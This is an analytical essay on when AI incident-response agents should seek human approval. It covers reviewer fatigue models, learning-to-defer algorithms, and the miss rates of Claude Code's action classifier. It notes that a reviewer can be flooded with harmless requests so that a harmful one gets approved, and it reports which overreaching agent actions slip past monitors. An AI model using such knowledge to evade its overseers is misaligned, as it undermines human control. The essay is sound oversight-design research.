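Suppose 2% of proposals are faulty, approving a faulty fix rather than denying it adds 120 minutes of outage, and approval takes five minutes. A perfect reviewer saves 2.4 minutes per proposal on average, less than half the five-minute wait. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about 20 seconds. That is only slightly longer than volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues spent on the shortest prompt.

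At this fault rate, a five-minute wait for a reviewer who catches every fault is justified only if a faulty fix would add more than four hours of outage. That threshold rises to about seven hours if the reviewer catches 60% of faults, and to about 31 hours if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

Wrongful denials also add downtime. If the reviewer denies 1% of sound fixes, and each denial leads to 30 minutes of manual repair, that adds 0.3 minutes per proposal. This cancels out nearly all the time the least careful reviewer saves.

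This result is an average over all proposals, but a team can use different rules for different fixes. If 10% of database failovers (switches to a standby copy) were faulty, a reviewer who caught 60% of the faults would save 7.2 minutes per proposed failover, which justifies the five-minute wait.

The answer also changes when a fix could destroy data. AWS took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database, and without the hidden copy the coursework might never have been recovered. Downtime is a poor measure of permanent loss, but a team can ask how long an outage it would accept to avoid losing the data. The last row of the next table assumes 100 hours. Each figure is the number of minutes saved per proposal when 2% of proposals are faulty, for comparison with the five-minute wait.

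| Harm from a faulty fix | Catches 100% | Catches 60% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour outage | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 24-hour outage | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Data loss as bad as a 100-hour outage | 120 | 72 | 16 |

Even poor review is worth a five-minute wait for commands that could permanently delete data. Deletions are also rarely urgent, although freeing space on a full disk can be. For a routine restart of a service that is completely down, even good review may not be worth the wait.

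The case for requiring approval is also stronger in a partial outage. If only 10% of requests are failing, a five-minute wait loses as many requests as half a minute of full outage. A reviewer who catches 60% of faulty fixes would then prevent more downtime than the wait adds, if a faulty fix would take the whole service down for two hours.

### Time pressure and reliance on advice

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but urgency may lower it when waiting does the most harm. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying sets of rules to their symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some of the 316 people in the main experiment worked against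 on-screen timers. The table shows how often people followed the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Answered first, then saw the advice | 36% | 44% |

The rise for people who saw the advice first is too large to be explained by chance. If time pressure reduced an engineer's catch rate by the same amount, from 59% to 41%, the gate in the two-hour example would save 1.0 minutes per proposal instead of 1.4. However, the puzzles were easier to check than an incident fix, and the AI's advice was flawed far more often than the example team's proposals. Time pressure also made good advice more valuable. With the timer, people's average score fell from 66% to 51% without the AI, but only from 77% to 74% when they saw the advice first.

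In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and their reliance on flawed advice didn't rise significantly. Once they had worked against a timer, they kept working quickly without one. An engineer who gets used to approving fixes quickly during outages might keep doing so when there is no outage.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, before and after they saw a facial-recognition system's answer. People changed their answers for 17.7% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten. Much of this switching was sensible, since the system was right 92% of the time and people were less accurate after a shorter look. They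 weren't significantly more likely to accept the system's errors under time pressure, but it made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to show whether pressure has that effect.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images with an AI's help. Under time pressure, their errors became larger but not more frequent, and their reliance on the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7% but didn't make people rely more on an automated aid. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it.

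Whether people form their own answer before seeing the AI's may explain some of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people formed their own view first, and giving them less time to reconsider it usually made them rely less on the AI. Perhaps people under time pressure stick with the first answer they have, which at an approval gate is usually the agent's.

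Some people are also more easily swayed by AI advice than others. Pathology experts who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided judgement relied less on the AI. In the face-matching experiment, when the system was wrong, people switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, compared with 7% if they had been sure. In the alien puzzles, people who often followed flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised these people's accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70%. A new engineer facing an unfamiliar failure may therefore benefit most from diagnosing it before seeing the agent's diagnosis.

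People may not notice that they are relying on AI more. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four for a programming task. They estimated that AI saved 45% of the work steps with the short limit and 31% with the long one, but the two groups reported almost the same mental load. The researchers were testing their estimate and assumed that time pressure increases reliance. They also measured how much work the developers handed over, not whether the developers accepted the AI's mistakes.

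Sleepiness doesn't necessarily make people more suggestible. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) suggested a number to 104 people before asking them to estimate quantities such as the population of Rome. Participants woken by phone between 2:30 and 4 a.m. were sleepier and reported making less effort than those tested in the afternoon, but the suggested number swayed them no more. An arbitrary number is easier to dismiss than a plausible diagnosis, though. The paper also cites a study in which junior officers woken for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions. A newly woken engineer could therefore be no more trusting than usual but still fail to work out what is wrong with a proposal.

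### Preparing the evidence before the page

Google's AI Alert system intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, and typically has about two minutes to collect logs, recent changes and similar past incidents. The delay is worthwhile if the evidence saves the engineer more than two minutes of investigation. In a total outage, it would be safer to page the engineer immediately and add the evidence when it is ready. Delaying the page for the seven minutes Meta's agent typically needs would use a sixth of the monthly downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target.

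*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a faster agent at AWS, which posted its first comment on an incident after a median of 36 seconds. D'Antonio and Xie studied 232 incidents but couldn't establish whether the agent shortened them. The weekly average time to resolve an automatic alert ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days, so a saving of a few minutes would have been undetectable.

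At Meta, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter in incidents where engineers used the AI agent Diviner, even though people still chose the fix. Diviner may account for only part of that difference, because Ghosh and colleagues compared groups of incidents that could have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a team can save a lot of time on the investigation and still have a person choose the fix.

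Preparation can improve scrutiny by giving the engineer something to check immediately. It can also lead the engineer to settle on a wrong explanation, and Diviner identified the exact cause in only 45% of the cases Meta scored. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Alert emphasises facts with links to their sources over speculative conclusions, which seems a sensible precaution.

### When nobody answers in time

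A time limit on approval needs a default for when nobody responds. If the default is denial, the outage continues until someone does. Default approval caps the wait, but the fixes that run this way get no human scrutiny.

Based on the earlier numbers, an unreviewed fix with a 2% chance of adding 120 minutes of outage adds an average of 2.4 minutes. If the service is completely down and the engineer probably won't answer for another 15 minutes, running the fix without approval is the better choice, even if that engineer would have caught every fault. A deletion with the same 2% chance of doing as much harm as a 100-hour outage has an expected harm equal to 120 minutes of outage, so it should be denied if nobody answers. A fix for a service that is merely slow can also wait for a person.

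A default to action may also lead engineers who are unsure to let the limit expire instead of taking responsibility for a decision. A countdown on the screen could add to the pressure, as the timers did in the alien experiment. Stopping the clock once the engineer opens the proposal would probably be better, so that the limit applies only when nobody is there. The log should record expired requests separately from approvals.

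### A second approver

The limit could also trigger a page to somebody else. Some teams at Google have a secondary on-call engineer who handles pages that the primary one misses. This adds little work when the first person responds and can save a lot of time when they don't. Incident.io advises companies to keep the share of pages that the first person misses below 20%. If two engineers each missed 20% of pages independently, they would both miss only 4% of them.

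Requiring both to approve slows the response, since at least one of them would miss the page 36% of the time. If each caught 60% of faults independently, together they would catch 84%. In the two-hour example, catching those additional faults saves about 35 seconds per proposal, so the second approval is worthwhile only if it arrives within 35 seconds of the first. Requiring both makes more sense for a command that could destroy data.

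If the gate pages two people and accepts the first answer, the wait is shorter, but the less careful reviewer may usually answer first and so make most of the decisions.

### Approving fixes in advance

A team can eliminate the wait by deciding during working hours which fixes the agent may run and under what conditions. Several engineers can then examine each type of fix properly, without the time pressure of an outage. But nobody examines the particular incident before the agent acts. Google, whose agent handles minor incidents this way, also has emergency controls that let engineers pause all agent actions at once.

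The conditions for applying a fix without approval matter as much as the fix itself. A team might let the agent restart one prod-api server at a time when its memory use exceeds 90%, but no more than twice a week. The first two restarts would happen without waking anyone. A third would need an engineer's approval, because by then it should be clear that restarts aren't fixing the memory leak.

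## Models of how many proposals a tiring reviewer should see

When a team approves routine fixes in advance, its engineers get fewer requests and may give each one more attention. But nobody can catch a bad fix that runs automatically, so a team can also send too few requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan calculates the best number of requests to send a reviewer who tires.

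### Perfect for 25 requests, then worse

Turan's imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For the nth request, the chance is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

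Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through if the guard scored it too low or a tired reviewer approved it.

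| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The argument for escalating less depends entirely on the assumption that the reviewer tires. If the reviewer never tired, a guard that escalated every proposal would let no bad fix through.

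The percentages themselves are a poor guide for an operations team. *Headroom*, Turan's online demonstration, shows 64–72% as the safest share to escalate, but two-thirds of the actions in the dataset are dangerous, compared with 2% of the example team's proposals. Turan also counts the 52 actions that needed approval as dangerous. An attentive engineer might rightly approve many of these, but the model counts a tired reviewer's approval of any of them as a failure, so the 42% does not estimate how often harm occurs.

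### A shift with 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions during a shift, of which the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th are harmful, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the agent escalates everything, the reviewer's chances of missing the harmful actions are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, respectively. On average, 2.2 of the five get through.

The next table compares this policy with three others. Its figures are averages over every position in the queue, because the harmful actions could come anywhere in it.

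| Requests sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Average catch rate | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 56% | 2.2 |
| 40, including 90% of the harmful ones | 4.5 | 94% | 0.8 |
| 10, including half of the harmful ones | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 40 picked at random | 2 | 94% | 3.1 |

Escalating 40 well-chosen actions lets through about a third as many harmful ones as escalating everything. Escalating only ten is slightly worse than escalating everything, even though the reviewer never gets tired, because half of the harmful actions never reach them.

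The last row shows the condition on which the benefit depends. The reviewer is just as alert as in the second row, but three harmful actions run without review. In general,

harmful actions let through = H × (1 − s × R)

where H is the number of harmful actions, s the share of them that the agent escalates, and R the reviewer's average catch rate. For 40 requests to beat 100, s × 94% must exceed 56%, so the 40 must include at least 59% of the harmful actions. A random 40 would include 40% of them. In this model, fewer requests help only if the agent ranks risk well.

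If the agent can't rank risk at all, it should escalate everything, however tired the reviewer gets, because even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a harmful action.

### Asking about the riskiest actions first

In Turan's model, a harmless request does damage only by tiring the reviewer before later ones. If the reviewer saw the 40 riskiest actions first and the other 60 afterwards, only 0.6 harmful actions would get through, slightly fewer than if the 60 ran automatically. If the reviewer's time didn't matter, the best policy would be to escalate every action, riskiest first.

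An on-call engineer usually can't work in that order, because proposals arrive one at a time and customers may be waiting. But an agent could hold non-urgent requests, such as a request to delete old log files, until the end of the shift.

The model also gives a rough rule for deciding whether to add a request at the start of a shift. With the 40 well-chosen requests, about 1.8 harmful actions come 25th or later. An extra request pushes each of these back one place and lowers the chance of catching it by two percentage points, so the reviewer misses about 0.036 more harmful actions in total. Adding the request is therefore worthwhile only if its action has more than a 3.6% chance of being harmful. The 60 actions left out have an average chance of 0.8%. Because earlier requests make later harmful actions harder to catch, someone could get a harmful action approved by flooding the reviewer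 with harmless requests first.

Turan's guard didn't rank the 125 actions well. To get every dangerous action to the reviewer, it had to escalate almost all the safe ones too. Replacing its language model, Anthropic's Haiku, with the stronger Sonnet helped only modestly. The guard might do better on ordinary actions, since Turan chose hard ones.

A team can check its agent's ranking by auditing a random sample of the actions that ran automatically. In the example, 100 audited actions would contain about five harmful ones if the agent had picked its 40 requests at random, but about one if those requests had included 90% of the harmful actions.

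### What measured reviewers do

Turan suggests a human study to replace the assumed fatigue curve, and acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed each action blocked only 60% of the bad ones, although they saw 18 requests, well within a capacity of 25.

Another group in that experiment comes close to testing the policy derived from the model. A language model automatically approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to a person. Those ten included all seven bad actions, so the ranking was perfect for this purpose. People in this group blocked 54% of the bad actions, so fewer prompts didn't noticeably help them. The session may have been too short for anyone to tire.

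Anthropic's testers did get worse, with their catch rate falling from about 17% early on to 5% later. But a reviewer with those rates would catch fewer than one of the five harmful actions on average, whether the agent escalated all 100 actions or only the best 40.

Much larger studies of long sessions in breast-cancer screening show little or no decline in performance. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed almost three million mammogram readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. They estimate that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth reading in a batch, 86.9% at the hundredth and 82.4% at the three-hundredth. These figures leave out cancers that both of a woman's radiologists missed, so the true catch rates were lower.

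If an approver's catch rate declined as slowly as that, escalating all 100 actions would let about 0.6 harmful ones through, and escalating the best 40 would let 1.0 through. Escalating only 40 would be better only if they included more than 99% of the harmful actions. The model's result that sending fewer requests is better would then be wrong for almost any real agent, at least if the only aim were to catch harmful actions.

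*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no decline in the share of cancers that 360 experts in England caught over the course of 200 cases. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. An approval log with the same pattern, more approvals and less time on each, would look like fatigue, but in this study the drop in recalls reflected fewer false alarms.

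These experts could choose their own pace and breaks, which on-call engineers often can't. They were also doing the job they had trained for, with a patient's health at stake. Engineers probably fall between these experts and Anthropic's testers, but that range is too wide for a team to decide whether to send 40 requests or 100.

### Recovery between shifts

Turan's reviewer never recovers, and the model doesn't specify what period the capacity C covers. Each of the example team's five engineers sees 80 proposals a month. With a capacity of 25 and no recovery during the month, the team would approve about 2.8 of the eight faulty proposals. If the engineers recovered fully each night, they would approve none, because the whole team gets only 13 proposals a day and no one would reach the limit.

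Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that reviewers recover fully between sessions and not at all within them. Its simulated reviewer also needs to warm up. In one image-recognition test, accuracy starts at 70% to 90%, peaks after 5 to 20 images, and then falls towards 40% to 50%. A warm-up seems realistic for an engineer who has just woken, but Zhang and colleagues also simulated their reviewers instead of measuring real ones.

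The screening experts' behaviour suggests that recovery is partial. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of sessions that followed at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes. This shows that a break changes people's willingness to raise an alarm, but not that it helps them catch more, since the share of cancers the experts caught stayed the same throughout.

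### Busy instead of tired

Reviewers might also check less because other work is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who never tires but whose time becomes more valuable as the queue grows. The reviewer examines a piece of AI output only if the probability that it contains an error exceeds

cost of a minute of review / (κ × cost of a missed error)

where κ measures how quickly review finds errors. If κ is 1 per minute, each minute of review removes 63% of the remaining chance of missing an error.

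Suppose 2% of proposed fixes are faulty and a faulty one adds 120 minutes of outage. If one service is down, each minute of review adds a minute of downtime, and Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives a best review time of 53 seconds. If a second service is down and waiting for the same engineer, each minute of review adds two minutes of downtime, and the best review time falls to 11 seconds. With three services down, it falls to zero, so the engineer should approve the fix without reviewing it.

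That rubber-stamping minimises expected downtime, given those numbers, and is not a result of habit or laziness. A busy engineer needs a colleague to take some of the incidents, whereas the remedy for tiredness is rest. In this model, careful review returns as soon as the queue clears.

A fixed capacity is doubtful for the same reason. In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating a submarine operator's capacity from data the vessel already records, such as the number of nearby ships and recent manoeuvres. An on-call system could similarly use the number of open incidents and the time of night. Conklin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such data predict how well people review, and they warn that sending fewer cases to busy operators could encourage them to rubber-stamp the rest.

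### Data that would fit the curve

To replace Turan's assumptions, researchers would need to measure the catch rate of fresh reviewers, the point at which it starts to fall, how fast it falls, and where it levels off. They could plant faults of similar difficulty at random positions in engineers' queues, for example at the 5th, 25th, 50th and 100th request. Every engineer should reach the last position, and the researchers should record how many requests were waiting when each fault appeared. A catch rate that depends on how many requests the engineer has already reviewed would support Turan's model, while one that depends on how many are still waiting would better fit Bartolucci and Vivo's. Planting some faults soon after breaks of an hour, a night and several days would show how quickly people recover.

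They would also need a better definition of a fault. Turan labelled all 125 actions alone. When Turan had a language model label them in the roles of three different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. For incident fixes, several engineers could agree on the planted faults in advance.

By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 40% one would take nearly 400 planted faults across the four positions. At ten a month, the example team would need more than three years, so a vendor or a group of companies would have to pool their tests.

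## Algorithms that choose which proposals to escalate

Sending an engineer 40 requests instead of 100 helps only if the agent can pick the right 40. The oldest rule for choosing is based on how confident a system is in its own answer. C. K. Chow described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to answer. Newer methods also estimate how well a person would do, and some account for how busy or tired that person is.

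### Asking when the agent is unsure

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining to answer. Under Chow's rule, the system declines whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. An agent with those penalties would carry out a fix with less than a 20% chance of being faulty, drop one with more than an 80% chance, and ask a person about anything in between.

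*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio that sets the threshold when the costs are different:

threshold = (cost of asking − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

If asking means a five-minute wait and a faulty fix adds 120 minutes of outage, the threshold is 5/120, or about 4%.

The rule can become useless when the two kinds of error are weighted more unequally. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan assumed that letting a forbidden action run was 50 times as bad as escalating one needlessly. Under that assumption, the guard should escalate any action with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden. It could rarely rule out a risk that small for Turan's 125 difficult actions, so the best policy under that weighting was to escalate almost all of them.

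The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. For example, if the threshold is 4% and an agent estimates a 3% chance of a fault when the true chance is 10%, the agent would skip a question it should ask.

### Asking when the person would do better

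Chow's rule takes no account of how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. In their example, a model has trouble recognising skin cancers that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

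Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a general objective. Let r be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the system handles it. The system should minimise the average, over all cases, of

(1 − r) × agent's loss + r × (person's loss + cost of asking)

Each case contributes one of these two terms, so the best policy is to pick the smaller one every time. The agent should therefore escalate when the person's expected loss plus the penalty for asking is less than the agent's own expected loss.

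In the earlier example, a database failover has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a faulty failover would add 120 minutes of outage. If the agent carries it out without asking, the expected loss is 12 minutes. Asking adds a five-minute wait, and the approver wrongly denies 1% of sound fixes, each of which then takes 30 minutes of manual repair. The table shows the expected loss from asking, in minutes.

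| Approver's catch rate | Faults still approved | Sound fixes denied | Wait | Total | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 10.1 | Yes |
| 40% | 7.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 12.5 | No |
| 13.6% | 10.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 15.6 | No |

The agent should escalate the same failover to an engineer who knows the database well but not to one who would miss most of the faults. This result is uncomfortable because not escalating means running a risky fix without review. It arises because the agent can only run the fix or escalate it. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes four options: carry out the fix, escalate it, gather more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. If the approver is likely to miss faults, gathering more evidence could well be the best option. The agent could also page somebody else.

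This theory also doesn't fully match an approval gate. When the model of Madras and colleagues passes on a case, the person makes their own decision, but an approver sees the agent's recommendation and may simply follow it. A team that estimated an engineer's loss from incidents they diagnosed alone would probably overestimate how well that engineer reviews proposals. A better estimate would use decisions the engineer made with a proposal on the screen, such as those on planted faults.

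### Six proposals and two reviews

So far, each escalation decision has been independent of the others. If an engineer can review only B proposals per shift, the agent should rank them by the expected benefit of review. Turan lists a policy of this kind as future work. Ignoring waits and wrongful denials, the expected benefit is the chance of a fault times the harm it would do times the approver's catch rate, which is the same product used in the earlier downtime calculation.

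The next table works it out for six invented proposals. Harm and benefit are in minutes of outage.

| Proposal | Chance it is faulty | Harm if faulty | Catch rate | Expected harm without review | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | 50% | 4 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Change a firewall rule | 30% | 60 | 10% | 18 | 1.8 |
| Add two servers | 20% | 10 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Roll back the payment service | 10% | 120 | 60% | 12 | 7.2 |
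| Resize the orders database | 5% | 400 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Delete old log files | 1% | 600 | 70% | 6 | 4.2 |

Suppose B is 2. The agent is most uncertain about the restart, which has a 50% chance of being faulty, and next about the firewall rule. Reviewing those two would save only three minutes on average, because a bad restart does little harm and this approver doesn't know enough about networks to spot a bad firewall rule. Reviewing the two with the largest expected harm, the database and the firewall rule, would save 11.8 minutes, while reviewing the two with the largest benefit, the database and the rollback, would save 17.2.

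The firewall rule is still dangerous. A network engineer who caught 60% of such faults would save 10.8 minutes by reviewing it, more than any review in the table saves. The agent should therefore send the rule to such an engineer, or hold it back if nobody suitable is available.

Proposals arrive one at a time, so an agent can't rank them all before choosing which to escalate. It can get the same result by setting a minimum benefit that justifies a reviewer's attention and escalating only proposals above that threshold. Any threshold between 4.2 and 7.2 minutes would select the database and the rollback. The lower figure is what the team would gain from a third review. If the agent sends more than two requests in a typical shift, the team should raise the threshold.

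Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was time to review only 144. One method ranked the answers by the risk that they were wrong. The other ranked them by value, calculated by multiplying that risk by how easy the error would be to correct and how much it mattered. Nearly all the answers that each method selected were wrong, but the benchmark could automatically correct about 102 of those selected by value and 43 of those selected by risk. After those corrections, 72% of the wrong answers remained with the value ranking and 88% with the risk ranking.

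This experiment had no human reviewers, and Park and colleagues assigned the scores for ease of correction themselves. Their value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because those were harder to correct. This is less of a problem at an approval gate, where an engineer only needs to notice the fault and can deny a bad fix without knowing the right one.

Reviews also take different amounts of time. Park and colleagues divide each review's benefit by the time it takes, but point out that this shortcut can miss the best combination. Suppose an engineer has ten minutes. One review takes six minutes and saves nine, and two others each take five minutes and save seven. The six-minute review saves the most per minute, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would save 14 minutes.

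### Fraud alerts and a team with limited time

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for teams whose members have limited time and whose mistakes vary in seriousness. A classifier estimates whether each case is fraudulent, and another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. A solver then divides the cases among the analysts and the classifier to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's quota. Training gives more weight to more serious mistakes.

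DeCCaF needs only one expert's opinion on each training case, whereas earlier methods for teams generally needed every expert's. This suits an on-call team because usually only one engineer decides on each fix.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million artificial bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. Another model flagged suspicious applications for review by nine simulated analysts, whose accuracy varied by case. The table shows the average cost per 100 flagged applications at the lower of two flagging rates, counting a missed fraud as 1.

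| Cost of a missed fraud, compared with a wrongful rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Rival learning method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 times | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 18 times | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 times | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4% across all six scenarios, apparently compared with the rival method. It clearly beat random assignment in five of them. The exception was the scenario in the top row, where a missed fraud was 88 times as costly as a wrongful rejection. At that ratio, the model of the analysts couldn't reliably predict who would be right. This matters for incidents because a bad fix can also do far more harm than a needless denial.

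The experiment mainly tested who should get each case. Alves and colleagues fixed the share of cases at about a tenth for the classifier and for each analyst, so people always decided around 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many cases a system should escalate.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the escalation rule together so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues also object to this approach, arguing that the classifier will be weakest on the cases it escalates, which is dangerous if people become unavailable. This is a serious objection for an on-call team, because the agent may have to decide what to do about those cases if nobody answers a page at 4 a.m.

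### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF's quotas limit how many cases an analyst gets, but its simulated analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first. Zhang and colleagues built FALCON for reviewers whose accuracy changes as they work, using the simulated fatigue curve described earlier. FALCON decides whether to escalate each image based on the image and how many the reviewer has already handled. It learns by trial and error to maximize correct answers while keeping the share of images it escalates within set limits. A difficult image may therefore go to the reviewer early in a session but stay with the AI later.

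Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, photographs that evoke emotions, slides of colon tissue and microscope images of mouse bone. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the reviewer. FALCON beat the next-best method by 3.0 points on the everyday photographs (74.0 to 71.0) and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three datasets. The next table shows how its lead on the everyday photographs varied with the pattern of fatigue when each method could train on that pattern.

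| Simulated reviewer | Best rival | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires gradually | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images | 67.4 | 72.4 |

When the reviewer barely tired, tracking fatigue improved results by less than a point, and using both kinds of decision-maker did no better than leaving every image to one of them.

To make the simulation more realistic, Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, although the reviewer was still simulated. The much larger Norwegian and English screening studies found little or no such decline. If engineers tire as slowly as the radiologists in those larger studies, an on-call team would gain little from FALCON. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring,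 which is doubtful when one proposal is to restart a server and the next is to change a payment database.

### When requests pile up

As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the bar for escalating should be higher when other requests are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system in which a language model either answers a question itself or adds it to an expert's queue. The best policy is to escalate only when the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of one more review, including the delay it causes for other questions.

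Their formula for clearing a queue shows roughly how large this effect is. If each review takes five minutes on average and no more requests arrive, adding a request to a queue of b requests adds 5 × (b + 1) minutes of waiting, or five minutes if the queue is empty. A fix with an expected harm equivalent to 12 minutes of waiting should therefore go to the engineer if no more than one request is already waiting, but not if two are.

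This policy lets riskier fixes run unreviewed when several things break at once. *An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes a recovery agent, AURORA, that similarly becomes less cautious. It normally acts only when it is sufficiently certain of the cause, but it lowers that threshold when it detects several anomalies. With a fixed threshold, it would do nothing in nearly every such case, even when one cause was clearly dominant and the service was about to collapse. The threshold stops falling after the third anomaly and can't go below a set minimum. A minimum like this is essential because a burst of false alarms would otherwise lead the agent to act with too little certainty.

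Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that affects any agent that learns when to ask. Their system gets feedback on an answer only if it escalates the question. If its first few answers to some kind of question happen to be right, it may stop escalating such questions and so never get feedback on its mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its accuracy.

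The algorithm's accuracy estimates are very pessimistic. With 1,000 decisions ahead, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only 5%, while 100 out of 100 give 92%. If asking took up five minutes and an error took up 120, the algorithm would need about 208 right answers in a row before it stopped asking about that kind of fix. For most patterns, an agent could not collect nearly that many in the two to four weeks of observation that Microsoft recommends. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right, but a real reviewer could give all 208 approvals without examining the fixes.

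### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Auto mode in Claude Code gives most reviews to another model, so it doesn't have to predict a tired person's errors. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage examines only the actions the first flagged, and reasons about them before deciding.

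The error rates given earlier come from tests on real actions by Anthropic's staff and are for both stages combined. The table adds the rates for the first stage alone.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overreaching actions through. The test set had only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The set includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

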